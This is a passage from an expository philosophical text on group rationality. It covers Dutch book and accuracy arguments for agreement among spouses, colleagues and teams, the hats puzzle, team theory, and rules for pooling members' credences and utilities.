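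### How much the spouses have to care

With a joint account, each spouse's loss is fully the other's too. Many couples and colleagues are somewhere between that and complete indifference. A short calculation, which is not Christensen's or Rowbottom's, shows how much the spouses must care about each other before the bets are sure to hurt both.

Suppose each spouse values a dollar of the other's at w dollars of his or her own. When w is 0, they care no more about each other's money than strangers do, and when w is 1, they might as well have a joint account. The bets are then worth the following amounts to each of them:

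| What happens | To the husband | To the wife |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | −3 + 2w | 2 − 3w |
| It does not rain | 1 − 2w | −2 + w |

The husband is worse off in both cases once w is above 1/2. The wife gains from rain until w reaches 2/3, so both are certain to be worse off only when w exceeds 2/3. At w = 0.6, for example, rain leaves the husband $1.80 worse off by his valuation and the wife 20 cents better off by hers.

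The threshold for w depends on how much the two people disagree. If one sells a ticket at p and the other buys the same ticket at q, both are sure to be worse off only when w is greater than both p/q and (1 − q)/(1 − p). The threshold is 4/9 for Ada and Cleo, at 0.4 and 0.9, and about 0.98 for credences of 0.50 and 0.51. So when people disagree only slightly, their interests have to be almost identical before both are sure to be worse off.

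But the spouses have a reason to talk even without certainty. By the husband's credence, his wife's bet has an expected value of −$1, because he thinks she has a 25% chance of winning $2 and a 75% chance of losing $2. By her credence, his bet also has an expected value of −$1. Each therefore expects the other's bet to cost them w dollars, which is more than zero if they care about each other's money at all. Both would like to stop one of the bets, but each would choose the other's.

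This makes common interest a matter of degree. It also makes the sure loss less important than it seemed, since a couple with w = 0.3 still has something to discuss even though they face no guaranteed loss that both would recognize.

### Several ways to share an interest

The calculation assumes that the spouses care only about money. But people can have a common interest without wanting all the same things. In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew uses an example of two groups of conservationists to show why this matters.

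In one group, every member cares only about the biodiversity of a particular ecosystem, and any given outcome has the same utility for every member. Whatever is best for one is therefore best for all, and the total utility of a group of ten is ten times the utility of any member.

In the other group, the members care mainly about biodiversity but also care deeply about their families, some of whom are farmers. To use invented numbers, suppose the group has four members and could turn some farmland back into a wetland. Each member would gain 3 units of utility from the wetland, but two of them would also lose 8 units each because their relatives would lose their fields. The members' total utility would change by 12 − 16, or −4. The group should restore the wetland if its end is biodiversity, as one might think if that is what brought the members together, but it should leave the fields alone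 if its end is the members' total utility.

So a shared purpose neither guarantees that a group aims at total utility nor is required for it to do so. Pettigrew's example of a group with this aim but no shared purpose comes from a utilitarian who holds that the group of all sentient beings has maximum total utility as its end. Most of those beings have never heard of that end.

People who pool their payoffs have a common interest in the size of the pool, even if they disagree about how to use it. A husband and wife with a joint bank account may have different utilities, because he wants to spend the money on a boat and she on a piano. But a dollar less in the account is a loss for both, whichever they buy, and the Dutch book requires only that shared loss.

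The pool can contain something other than money. Easwaran and Stern imagine two congressmen from the same party, Paul and Mitch. Paul's credence that the stock market will go up in March is 2/3, so he arranges for the party to gain 1 point in the polls if the market rises and lose 2 if it falls. Mitch's credence is 1/3, so he arranges for it to gain 1 point if the market falls and lose 2 if it rises. The party loses a point either way. The two men may have separate ambitions, but both want the party to do well, and they have harmed it by failing to coordinate. If Nancy, who belongs to the other party, took Mitch's place, the same loss would not be a failure, and she might be delighted.

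Pettigrew chooses total utility as the condition for his practical argument. He borrows a view that Easwaran proposed for cities, on which a collective can have an end and is irrational if it doesn't provide the best available means to that end. He therefore applies Consensus only to groups that aim at total utility, total accuracy, or a weighted average of the two. He doesn't try to say what gives a group its end, which he calls a delicate question. This leaves open whether the wetland group ought to flood the fields, since that depends on the answer.

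Gillies probably could not accept this version of his condition. In *The subjective theory*, he calls measuring utility satisfactorily "a virtually impossible task" and doubts that even one person's pleasure from an hour of swimming can be compared with their pleasure from an hour of reading. If he is right, adding up the pleasures of different people would be no easier. He prefers bets in money, with stakes small enough not to harm the bettor but large enough to make him think. His argument is most convincing when the group's members share a fund or something else they can count.

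Some groups may be able to compare their members' utilities as well as count money. *Research*, a list of Kopec's papers, describes a draft arguing that members of small, cooperative groups who know a great deal about each other can do this, and that such groups ought to maximize their total utility. A married couple would probably qualify, but the investors in the copper market would not.

A shared interest in a subject is weaker than any of these. Easwaran and Stern's example is a pair of palaeontologists, Edward and Othniel, who compete to describe the dinosaurs and other fossils of western North America. Edward is 80% confident that the head of an *Elasmosaurus* belongs on the short end of its spine, and Othniel is 80% confident that it belongs on the long end. Their total inaccuracy by the Brier score is 0.68, and it would certainly fall to 0.50 if both became 50% confident. But each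 wants to be right and doesn't care whether his rival is. So they have no common interest in Gillies' sense, unless sharing a question is enough to give people a shared purpose. Easwaran and Stern admit that more needs to be said about when it is.

### From a sure loss to an obligation

This difficulty is serious for Gillies because scientific communities were among the groups he most wanted his argument to cover. In *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, Kopec first repairs Gillies' argument, then examines what further assumptions it needs to establish what a group of inquirers ought to do. The resulting norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended, but Kopec still thinks they matter for understanding how groups should inquire.

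The separation is useful even for Christensen's simple example. A repaired argument could prove that the couple will lose a dollar without showing why either spouse should care. Spouses with a joint account have a reason to care, because they share the loss. Inquirers rarely have a joint account, so they need a shared stake in something else, such as the accuracy of the whole group's beliefs. Colleagues who work down the hall from each other on the structure of one molecule may have such a stake, but Edward and Othniel don't, and neither do many scientists who read the same journals.

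Even a perfect common interest doesn't ensure that members will bet according to their credences. Rabinowicz designed the puzzle of the three players in hats as a case in which individually rational players would be collectively irrational even though they shared their goals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, individually rational people do badly together because each pursues her own goals. His attempt failed because, as he and Bovens found, a careful player would not volunteer for the second bet. Gillies' psychologist avoids this complication by betting with everyone on terms they have already accepted. If a bookmaker asks for volunteers instead, the complication returns, and a difference between two members' credences may not show how they would bet.

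### Agreeing on bets without agreeing in belief

Rowbottom's couple could protect their savings without either changing their mind about the rain. They could agree to treat rain as 40% likely whenever they bet joint money. In *Group level interpretations of probability*, Rowbottom defends the view that a group's degrees of belief are the betting quotients its members have agreed on, and that the members need not share those degrees of belief personally.

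A Dutch book can't show that a group needs more than this. A bookmaker profits from the prices at which people will trade, so if both spouses quote 0.4, the bookmaker has nothing to exploit, even though the husband's credence is 0.25 and the wife's is 0.5. The accuracy argument for Consensus is more demanding because it scores people's actual credences, and agreeing on prices doesn't improve their total score. Showing that the members should share a belief therefore requires that argument or another that isn't about money.

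However, agreed quotients only work if people stick to them. A ticket that pays $4 if it rains costs $1.60 at the agreed quotient of 0.4, but the husband privately thinks it is worth $1. If the bookmaker offers him $1.20 for one, he expects to make 20 cents by breaking the agreement and selling it. The bookmaker can then sell the same ticket to the wife for the agreed $1.60, and the couple loses 40 cents for certain.

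Loving his wife more wouldn't remove the temptation, because he expects the 20 cents to go into the joint account and so thinks he is helping both of them. Common interest gives him a reason to want what is best for the couple, but he and his wife still disagree about what that is. He wouldn't be tempted if he shared her credence. Since he doesn't, he has to give their agreement some weight even when his own judgement is against it if he is to keep it.

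One objection is that the spouses could agree on a plan instead of a number. This would work well for dinner, since they could buy pasta, which is fine in any weather. Easwaran and Stern reply that people who make plans often don't know what options each of them will face later. They therefore need to agree in advance on how large a possible gain must be, compared with the possible loss, to be worth the risk, and a betting quotient specifies this. The reply is persuasive for two traders who will see hundreds of offers a day, but less so for a couple with one meal to cook.

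The members may not even need to agree on one number. Gillies makes his bettor name a single quotient, but he remarks that real dealers quote different prices for buying and selling. Zappia points to work from 1961 in which Cedric Smith derives interval probabilities from the bets people accept. Suppose Ada will buy a $100 launch ticket for at most $35 and sell one for at least $65, while Cleo will buy for at most $60 and sell for at least $95. Their opinions differ, but the bookmaker can't buy a ticket for less than $65 or sell one for more than $60, so she can't profit from the difference. When people are unsure of their own credences, common interest requires only that their intervals overlap, at least for bets on a single event.

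None of this determines which degree of belief a group should agree on. The spouses would be equally safe from the bookmaker if they agreed on 0.3, 0.4 or 0.99. Rowbottom claims that one advantage of his account is that it lets us treat an agreement between experts as based on all their relevant background information combined. *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence* describes a Bayesian way to do this for people who act together with a common interest. They combine their evidence, treat the group as an agent in its own right, and adopt the degree of belief that the combined evidence supports.

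A group's combined evidence can support a credence that no member holds. For example, two doctors both begin with a credence of 0.5 that a patient has a certain disease. One sees a scan and the other a blood test, and each result is three times as likely if the patient has the disease as if she doesn't. Each doctor's credence rises to 0.75. They now agree, so they satisfy Consensus and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting against them. But if the two results are independent given the patient's condition, the odds of disease on the combined evidence are nine to one, and the doctors' credence should be 0.9.

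## What if the members share a goal but not their information?

The two doctors can reach 0.9 only by comparing their results. If they work in different hospitals and neither knows that the other has examined the patient, each will stay at 0.75. Both want the right diagnosis and fall short of it, but neither has done anything wrong. They are excused because they don't meet Gillies' second condition, good lines of communication.

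Easwaran and Stern hold more generally that the arguments from sure loss and from accuracy apply to a group if and only if its members share the value at stake and can organize themselves to pursue it. The value may be money, a party's standing in the polls or the accuracy of the members' beliefs.

### Who counts as able to coordinate?

Two of their cases test the condition about coordination. Sheldon is a billionaire who runs a political action committee, which spends money on elections. He cares about Paul's party as much as Paul does, but the law forbids him to coordinate strategy with Paul. Suppose he takes Mitch's place in the earlier example, with a credence of 1/3 that the stock market will rise while Paul's is 2/3. The party loses a point whatever the market does. Easwaran and Stern see no irrationality here, because of the legal barrier.

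In the other case, set in 1965, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad are both working on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Julia is quite confident that if the Fibonacci numbers have a certain property, no such method exists. Yuri is quite confident that they have the property. But neither is very confident about the answer to Hilbert's problem.

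Suppose, using invented numbers, that Julia has credence 0.9 in her conditional claim, Yuri has credence 0.9 in his claim about the Fibonacci numbers, and both have credence 0.5 that no method exists. The two claims together entail that no method exists. Any probability function that matches Julia's credence in her claim and Yuri's in his gives at most 0.2 to at least one of the claims being false, so it must give at least 0.8 to there being no method. The pair therefore violates Consensus, although each of them is coherent. A single letter could have shown them both what they were missing, but the Cold War prevented it. Easwaran and Stern call this "just tragedy" and say that if anything was irrational, it was the political situation.

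Julia and Yuri have no way to reach each other, but Sheldon could presumably call Paul and break the law. When we say that he can't coordinate with Paul, we mean that it would be wrong or that the consequences for him would be too severe. We could equally say that he and Paul are able to coordinate, but that a point in the polls isn't worth a prosecution. The verdict on Sheldon is the same either way, but weighing the penalty against the gain explains why his excuse would be weaker if the penalty were a $10 fine.

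Saying that people "could have coordinated" is also ambiguous. Easwaran and Stern illustrate this with a man who drinks too much and can't remember the next morning what he learned the night before, so his credences in the morning don't fit the ones he had in the evening. Given what he had already drunk, he couldn't have made them fit in the morning. But he could have over the whole period, by drinking less. Easwaran and Stern think each of these ways of judging what he could have done gives rise to its own conception of rationality, and they don't choose between them.

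The same ambiguity arises for groups. Suppose a night nurse gives a patient a drug but doesn't record it, and the day nurse gives it again. If a plurality is open to criticism only when every member could have done better given what the others did, the ward escapes criticism because the night nurse's carelessness left the day nurse with no way of knowing about the first dose. This seems a poor way to judge the ward, even though it is a reasonable way to judge the day nurse.

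Groups can also prepare for such problems. Easwaran and Stern point out that a forgetful person may have good reason to take notes, and that groups should often give some members the job of keeping the others informed. Pettigrew makes a similar point in *Should we agree?*. Under his communication condition, Consensus doesn't apply to a group that has no way to communicate. But if the group could set up a way to communicate, the arguments for agreeing are also arguments for setting one up, as long as the group would gain more by agreeing than it would lose by doing so.

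### Two people and two coins

Some groups will still be unable to share what they know. Easwaran and Stern say that such a group should be as coherent as it can be. They mention several measures of how far a set of credences is from coherence, such as the size of the loss a bookmaker could guarantee. But a group that aims only to keep its members' credences close together can do worse than one that lets them diverge.

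Pettigrew shows why with an example about another Ada and a man called Baz. Someone will toss a fair coin twice. Ada will see only the first toss and Baz only the second. Beforehand, a central planner can tell them what credences to start with, called their *prior*, but she can't hear back from them, and they can't talk to each other. If each conditions on what they see, they are certain to end up disagreeing. They could avoid this, and satisfy Consensus perfectly, by ignoring what they see and keeping their prior credence of 0.5 in heads for each toss.

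Pettigrew doesn't give figures, but the comparison is easy to make with the Brier score. The table shows the inaccuracy of each person's credence in heads for each toss. The numbers are the same however the coins land.

| Plan | Ada, first toss | Ada, second toss | Baz, first toss | Baz, second toss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Each conditions on what they see | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

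Ignoring the evidence preserves agreement and doubles the inaccuracy.

The theorem behind Consensus still applies to their new credences. Suppose the first coin lands heads. Ada now has credence 1 in heads and Baz has 0.5, so their total inaccuracy for that toss is 0.25. If they both had 0.75, it would be 0.125. But Baz would need credence 0.75 in heads if the coin landed heads and 0.25 if it landed tails, and he doesn't know how it landed. His plan must give the same credence in any two situations that look the same to him, so he can't make this change. If he and Ada could talk, both would know both results and their inaccuracy would be zero.

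Conditioning can make the members less accurate about a single proposition. Ada and Baz each start with a credence of 0.25 that both coins will land heads. If the first lands heads and the second tails, Ada's credence rises to 0.5 and Baz's falls to 0. Their total inaccuracy about this proposition is then 0.25, compared with 0.125 if they had ignored the coins, because Ada's evidence is genuine but misleading. Averaged over the four ways the coins can land, though, conditioning gives a lower total inaccuracy, 0.25 rather than 0.375.

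Pettigrew recommends a norm called *Prior Consensus* for such a pair. They should have the same prior, and each should plan to condition on their own evidence. The common prior matters because there may be things that neither will learn about. If there were a third, possibly bent coin that neither would see, and their credences in heads were 0.4 and 0.6, they would gain by agreeing on 0.5, just as Ada and Cleo did with the rover. The planner can arrange this in advance because she doesn't need any information from them.

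Pettigrew defends the norm by judging the two priors and the two plans together. He argues that if Ada and Baz violate it, other available priors and plans would give them a higher total accuracy however the coins land, and still others would give them a higher expected payoff. The result follows from Briggs and Pettigrew's argument about one person's credences over time, which Michael Nielsen corrected and improved.

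Easwaran and Stern could accept all of this, because they also count a person's earlier and later selves as members of a plurality. When Ada ignores the coin, she agrees with Baz but no longer coheres with her earlier self, who had credence 1 in heads given that she saw heads. But the difference in accuracy explains why cohering with her earlier self should matter more than cohering with Baz, which counting every self as a member does not explain.

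### Three hats and a bookmaker

People who follow Prior Consensus will often disagree, so one might worry that a bookmaker can exploit them even though they have done everything right. The hats puzzle, discussed earlier as a difficulty for sure-loss arguments, seems to confirm this. Its three players have the same prior, update correctly and trust one another's rationality. They bet from a common fund, which each may use without asking the others, and they can't discuss the bets.

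Rabinowicz had the idea in 2001, after Bovens sent him a newspaper article about a mathematical puzzle with hats. Bovens published a version in *Four Brides for Twelve Brothers* (2006), set in ancient Thrace, where a penniless mother wins four gold coins for her daughters' dowries by betting with their suitors. He presented it as a real Dutch book against rational people. Anthony Williams later suspected that a rational player wouldn't take the second bet, and the full analysis in *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2010) shows he was right.

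The players are Alice, Bob and Carol, and their hats are mixed unless all three are the same colour. Six of the eight equally likely combinations of black and white are mixed. In the dark, the players therefore have a credence of 3/4 that the hats are mixed, so they pay $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if they are.

When the light goes on, anyone who sees a matching pair has a credence of 1/2 that the hats are mixed, and the bookmaker offers to buy back one ticket on mixed hats for $2. Exactly one player sees a matching pair if the hats are mixed, and all three do if the hats all match, so at least one player seems bound to accept.

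| Bet | Hats are mixed | Hats all match |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought for $3 | +$1 | −$3 |
| Ticket sold for $2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Group's total | −$1 | −$1 |

The bookmaker seems to make this profit without knowing anything that the players don't know.

But the scheme fails at the second ticket. Suppose Alice sees a matching pair and cares only about her own winnings. If Bob and Carol would also volunteer on seeing one, she is certain to sell the ticket when the hats are mixed but has only a one-in-three chance when they match. Her expected payoff from volunteering is

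½ × (−2) + ½ × ⅓ × 2 = −⅔.

*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* shows that if each of the others volunteers with probability p on seeing a matching pair, her expected payoff from volunteering is p(p − 3)/3. This is negative whenever p is above zero, so she should not volunteer.

Now suppose Alice cares about the group's winnings, so it doesn't matter to her who sells the ticket. If she volunteers, someone will certainly sell it, and the group is as likely to win $2 as to lose $2. If she keeps quiet while the others volunteer on seeing a matching pair, the ticket is sold only when all the hats match, because nobody else sees a matching pair when they are mixed. The group then has a 1/2 chance of winning $2 and no chance of losing money. Keeping quiet therefore raises the group's expected payoff from zero to $1.

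But Bob and Carol can reason in the same way. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, admit that there is "something fishy" about Alice's argument. She was counting on the others to sell the ticket when the hats match, but if they follow her reasoning, nobody will. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only her own. If the others keep quiet, Alice's expected gain is zero whether she volunteers or not, so she has no reason to change. A player who sees two different hats should never volunteer, since she knows that the ticket would lose. Given that, universal silence is the only equilibrium in which all three players follow the same strategy.

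This is a rather weak reason for silence, because Alice would do no worse by volunteering. The players have a stronger reason if they consider the plan before the light goes on. If all of them plan to volunteer on seeing a matching pair, someone is sure to sell the ticket. The group will lose $2 with probability 3/4 and win $2 with probability 1/4, so it loses $1 on average. If each instead plans to volunteer with probability p, the average loss is (3p² − p³)/2, which is zero only when p is zero. Players who must all follow the same plan should therefore plan to keep quiet.

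### A credence is not always a price

Alice's credence that the hats are mixed is 1/2, but she shouldn't offer to sell a ticket on it at half the stake. Her betting quotient therefore differs from her credence, even though nobody is risk-averse and the stakes are small.

If everyone volunteered on seeing a matching pair, getting the bet would itself be evidence that the hats are mixed. So the credence that should set Alice's price is her credence that the hats are mixed, given that she gets the bet:

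(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ⅓ × ½) = ¾.

At that credence a $4 ticket is worth $3, and she would be giving it away at $2.

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare this with asking a friend to drive into town and place a bet on snow. You think there is a 50% chance of snow, so paying $2 for a ticket that pays $4 if it snows looks fair. But snow usually follows a cold night, and after a cold night your friend's car probably won't start. So you are more likely to end up with the ticket if it is going to lose. Ramsey had already noticed that offering someone a bet could change the opinion it was supposed to measure. Here the offer changes nobody's opinion, but whether people accept it is still a poor guide to what they believe.

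The hats are a slightly odd example because the problem disappears when the players respond to it. Once they all keep quiet, Alice would be certain to get the bet if she volunteered, whatever colour the hats were. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore argue by contradiction. If the players' prices matched their credences, the chance of getting the bet would depend on the hats, and then the prices shouldn't match their credences. So an argument about a group has to specify how the bets reach its members, because a group with the same credences may lose money under one arrangement but not another.

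When Alice acts for the group, her offer matters only if it makes a difference. If Bob and Carol would volunteer on seeing a matching pair, her offer changes the outcome only when the hats are mixed, and then the ticket loses. Voters can face a similar problem. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine an expedition looking for okapis, animals that are hard to spot but hard to mistake for anything else. The members search separately, then vote on whether there are okapis in the area. A majority of yes votes releases money to study them.

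Suppose you saw nothing. Your vote matters only if the others are evenly divided, and if they are voting honestly, many of them must have seen an okapi, so you should vote yes. But if everyone who saw nothing reasons like this, the vote will be unanimous even when there are no okapis. One solution is for people who saw nothing to vote yes with a certain probability. Another is to change the number of votes required, so that the group does best when its members report what they saw.

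### Should you defer to what someone will believe?

The hats also refute a tempting principle about groups. Van Fraassen's *Reflection* principle tells a person to trust her future self. If she supposes that her future credence in X will be at most k, her credence in X on that supposition should also be at most k:

P(X | P′(X) ≤ k) ≤ k,

where P is her present credence and P′ her future one. Someone who violates this is open to a Dutch book. *Group-Reflection* extends the principle to other people. If you suppose that some member of your group will have a credence of at most k in X, your credence on that supposition should be at most k.

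Before the light goes on, Alice is certain that somebody will soon have a credence of 1/2 that the hats are mixed, so Group-Reflection requires her to lower her own credence from 3/4 to 1/2. But 3/4 is correct, and it is also the expected value of her own later credence. She is equally likely to see a matching pair, which would lower her credence to 1/2, or two different hats, which would raise it to 1. Bob and Carol are in the same position. Group-Reflection goes wrong because it makes her defer to whoever ends up with the lowest credence, and who that is depends on the hats.

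Bovens and Rabinowicz propose a restricted principle, on which you should defer to a member's later credence only if you think she is rational, shares your prior, and will have all the evidence you have now. You must also think she will have all the evidence that the other rational members with your prior will have by then. Nobody in the puzzle meets this standard, because the player who sees a matching pair can't see her own hat, which the others can see. The restricted principle therefore doesn't require Alice to change her mind.

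Bovens and Rabinowicz use this result against Christensen, who had argued that if Dutch books established rules about a person's credences over time, they would also establish the absurd rule that spouses must defer to each other. They reply that a Dutch book never establishes a rule by itself. Suppose someone proposes that we should all have a credence of 0.9 in tautologies. A person whose credence is 0.95 violates this rule, and a bookmaker can exploit her, but only because her credence should be 1. The Dutch book shows that something has gone wrong without showing what. But if people can violate a proposed rule without a Dutch book being possible, the rule needs revising, and they think this happened with Group-Reflection.

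The reply weakens Christensen's objection, but it also limits what Gillies can infer from a bookmaker's profit, because a loss to the couple doesn't prove that they should have agreed. Bovens and Rabinowicz think the problem in Christensen's story is probably that the husband doesn't trust his wife's judgement, perhaps because he finds her too pessimistic. If the spouses differ only because he has looked at the sky and she has read the forecast, they are more like Ada and Baz. A bookmaker would need to know both of their opinions to exploit that difference, and neither spouse knows both.

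### The best plan for a team

The hat players can sometimes do better than keeping quiet. Suppose the bookmaker raises her offer for the second ticket from $2 to $8/3, or about $2.67. She still makes a sure profit of 33 cents if someone always sells. But the group now wins $2.67 by selling a ticket when the hats match and loses only $1.33 by selling when they are mixed. How much the group can make depends on what the players can arrange.

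| What the players can do | Best plan, or what they do | Group's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore one another | Everyone who sees a matching pair volunteers | −$0.33 |
| They reason about one another but can't talk | Each volunteers with probability 0.29 on seeing a matching pair | $0.14 |
| They can agree on a plan before the light goes on | One named player volunteers if she sees a matching pair | $0.33 |
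| They can also talk after the light goes on | They sell only if the hats all match | $0.67 |

The first three results come from Bovens and Rabinowicz. The last assumes the players can tell each other everything they see, so they sell only in the one case in four where the ticket will lose the bookmaker money. The bookmaker is guaranteed a profit only in the first row.

The probability of 0.29 applies to players who care about the group. If they cared only about their own winnings, each would volunteer more often, hoping to be the one who sells the ticket. At this price, each would volunteer with a probability of about 0.63, and the group's average gain would fall to zero. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* compares such players to fishermen who put so many boats to sea that they can barely make a living. The shared goal makes a difference at this price, but it made none at the original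 price of $2, where selfish and group-minded players behaved in the same way.

The rows also show that coordination involves more than one ability. Agreeing on a plan before anyone has learned anything is worth 19 cents to group-minded players, and being able to share information afterwards is worth another 33. If talking after the light goes on costs them 50 cents, they should stick with their plan.

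Economists call people in this situation a *team*. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, treated team theory as a first step towards a scientific study of organizations. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. The theory covers how to divide the decisions and information among the members and what rules they should then follow. Radner places it between the theory of individual choice and game theory, where the players' interests may conflict.

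In mathematical terms, each member i observes something, Yᵢ, and follows a rule γᵢ that turns each possible observation into an action. The team chooses all the rules together to make the expected value of

U(γ₁(Y₁), …, γₙ(Yₙ), Z)

as high as possible, where U is the goal they share and Z is whatever else affects the result. Each rule can depend only on what that member observes. Nothing in the formula requires the members to have the same credences after they have made their observations. Ada and Baz fit it too, if we treat choosing a credence as an action and total accuracy as the goal.

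In the hats puzzle, the best rules don't even treat people with the same credence in the same way. If all three hats match, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a credence of 1/2 that the hats are mixed, but only the named player should volunteer. If a second player were also named, the group would be no more likely to sell the ticket when the hats match, since one volunteer is enough, but twice as likely to sell it when they are mixed. Its average gain would fall from 33 cents to nothing.

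A group can lose money needlessly even when each member does the best she can given what the others are doing. If the price is the original $2 and all three players volunteer regardless of the hats they see, Alice can't help by keeping quiet, because Bob or Carol will sell the ticket anyway. Neither of them can help alone either. Always volunteering is therefore also an equilibrium, though the group loses $1 on average. Bovens and Rabinowicz reject it because a player who sees two different hats would do better to keep quiet if there were any chance that the others might not volunteer. A team has a simpler reason to reject it, since the players would have lost nothing if they had all kept quiet.

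The team standard can be very hard to meet. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes a special case that Radner found, in which the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the costs are quadratic. In that case, at least one of the best sets of rules makes each member's action a linear function of what she observes. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. With three hats, each player has 16 possible rules for when to volunteer, which gives 4,096 combinations. With ten hats, each player could see 512 different patterns, and the number of possible rules for one player has 155 digits. The hat problem is symmetrical enough to allow shortcuts, but many real organizations are not, and their members may have to settle for rules that are good but not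 the best.

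## Can members with different aims choose as one rational agent?

Team theory assumes that members start with one shared goal and one shared prior, but most groups start with several of each. Dietrich (2021) observes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that economists still routinely treat households, firms and governments as single rational agents. In the usual sense, a group is such an agent if one probability function and one utility function, which measures how good each outcome is, could account for all its choices. A dictator would make any group rational in this sense, but it is much harder to achieve this while taking every member's views into account. The *Pareto condition*, which requires a group to prefer whatever all its members prefer, seems like a minimal requirement for taking those views into account.

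### Same aims, different credences

The easiest case is a group whose members want the same thing. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine that the board of Acme Corp is considering an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board thinks the anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half thinks the reverse. All the members think the two outcomes are independent and want only to maximize the company's expected profit. The board decides to set its credence in any proposition to the average of its members' credences.

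A stockbroker offers a ticket for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Each half of the board gives this a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, which makes the ticket worth about $20,560, so the board buys it. A year later, after the anvil factory has failed, the stockbroker offers a second ticket for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average credence in this is 1/2, so the ticket seems to be worth $18,500, and the board buys again.

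| After the anvils fail | Balloons succeed | Balloons fail |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +$17,000 | −$20,000 |
| Second ticket | −$18,000 | +$19,000 |
| Total | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

If the anvils had succeeded, she would have sold the board a ticket on the balloons succeeding, at the same price and with the same result. She could even announce all this in advance. Neither half of the board would buy the second ticket in both cases, so she couldn't do this to either half alone.

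Averaging, however, conflicts with conditionalization. The board's original credences gave 5/18 to the balloons succeeding alone and 4/18 to both factories failing, so when the anvils fail, conditionalization raises its credence in the balloons to 5/9. But each member's credence in the balloons stays the same, so the new average is still 1/2. The members who doubted the anvils also believe in the balloons, and they gave the anvils' failure twice the probability that the others did. Conditionalizing the average therefore gives them twice the weight, whereas averaging again weights all members equally.

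Could some other pooling rule do better? Suppose two detectives agree that one of Smith, Jones and Brown committed a theft. The first has credences of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 in their guilt, respectively, and the second has 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A rule that treats the detectives alike and the suspects alike must give Smith and Jones equal credence. If it also keeps the detectives' shared credence of 2/7 for Brown, Smith and Jones get 5/14 each.

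Then Smith turns out to have an alibi. The first detective now has 2/3 for Jones and 1/3 for Brown, while the second has 1/3 and 2/3, so the same reasoning gives the pair 1/2 for each suspect. But conditionalizing the pair's old credences gives 5/9 for Jones and 4/9 for Brown. No rule can therefore meet all four requirements: equal treatment of members, equal treatment of possibilities, respect for a shared credence, and conditionalization. Russell and colleagues also prove that, for two people, the other three requirements conflict even without equal treatment of possibilities. Unless one member dictates the answer, a rule that fits conditionalization can't determine the group's credence in a proposition solely from the members' credences in that proposition.

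Two kinds of rule remain. With a *fixed prior*, the group chooses one probability function at the start, such as the average of the members' original credences, and conditionalizes it on the members' evidence. The stockbroker can't exploit a group that follows this rule, but the rule doesn't account for later changes of opinion unless they make somebody certain of something.

The other surviving method is *geometric pooling*. For each complete way things could turn out, the group multiplies its n members' credences and takes the nth root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In Acme's case, half of the board gives 4/9 to the anvils succeeding alone and the other half gives 1/9, so the root is 2/9. The other three possibilities also come to 2/9, so each of the four is rescaled to 1/4. The board now thinks there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one factory will succeed. The first ticket is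 therefore worth only $18,500, and the board turns it down.

It does so against the judgement of every member, since all of them put the chance at 5/9. The rule's result also depends on how finely the board divides the possibilities. If the board considered only whether exactly one factory would succeed, it would get 5/9 and buy the ticket. But Russell and colleagues prove that geometric pooling, with equal or unequal weights for the members, is the only method that fits conditionalization, treats all possibilities alike and never jumps when the members' credences change slightly.

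### Same credences, different aims

Now suppose that the members agree about every probability but want different things. John Harsanyi proved the central theorem about this case in 1955. He assumed that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

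U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

Two lotteries with the same expected utilities for every member must be equally good for the group, so the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities for it. A coin toss between two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each member and for the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, preserves these halfway points.

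The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which may even be negative. To make them all positive, Dietrich strengthens the condition so that the group prefers one option to another whenever the first leaves no member worse off and at least one better off. A function that describes how someone chooses among lotteries may not measure how well their life is going, so the theorem may not be the argument for utilitarianism that Harsanyi thought it was.

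The assumption that the group maximizes expected utility is also disputable. Suppose a couple has one theatre ticket, and going is worth 1 to whichever of them gets it. If both people's utilities have equal weight, giving the ticket to him, giving it to her and tossing a coin all have the same expected utility. A couple that prefers the coin toss because it is fairer doesn't maximize expected utility, but it hardly seems irrational.

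For most groups, though, the assumption of shared probabilities is the hardest to satisfy. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree widely about how to get them.

### When both differ

Their own example is a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he will fight only if he is more than 5/6 sure of winning. Suppose each is 90% sure he will win. Each then expects a payoff of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so both prefer to fight, and the Pareto condition commits the pair to fighting. But their payoffs will add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they call off the duel.

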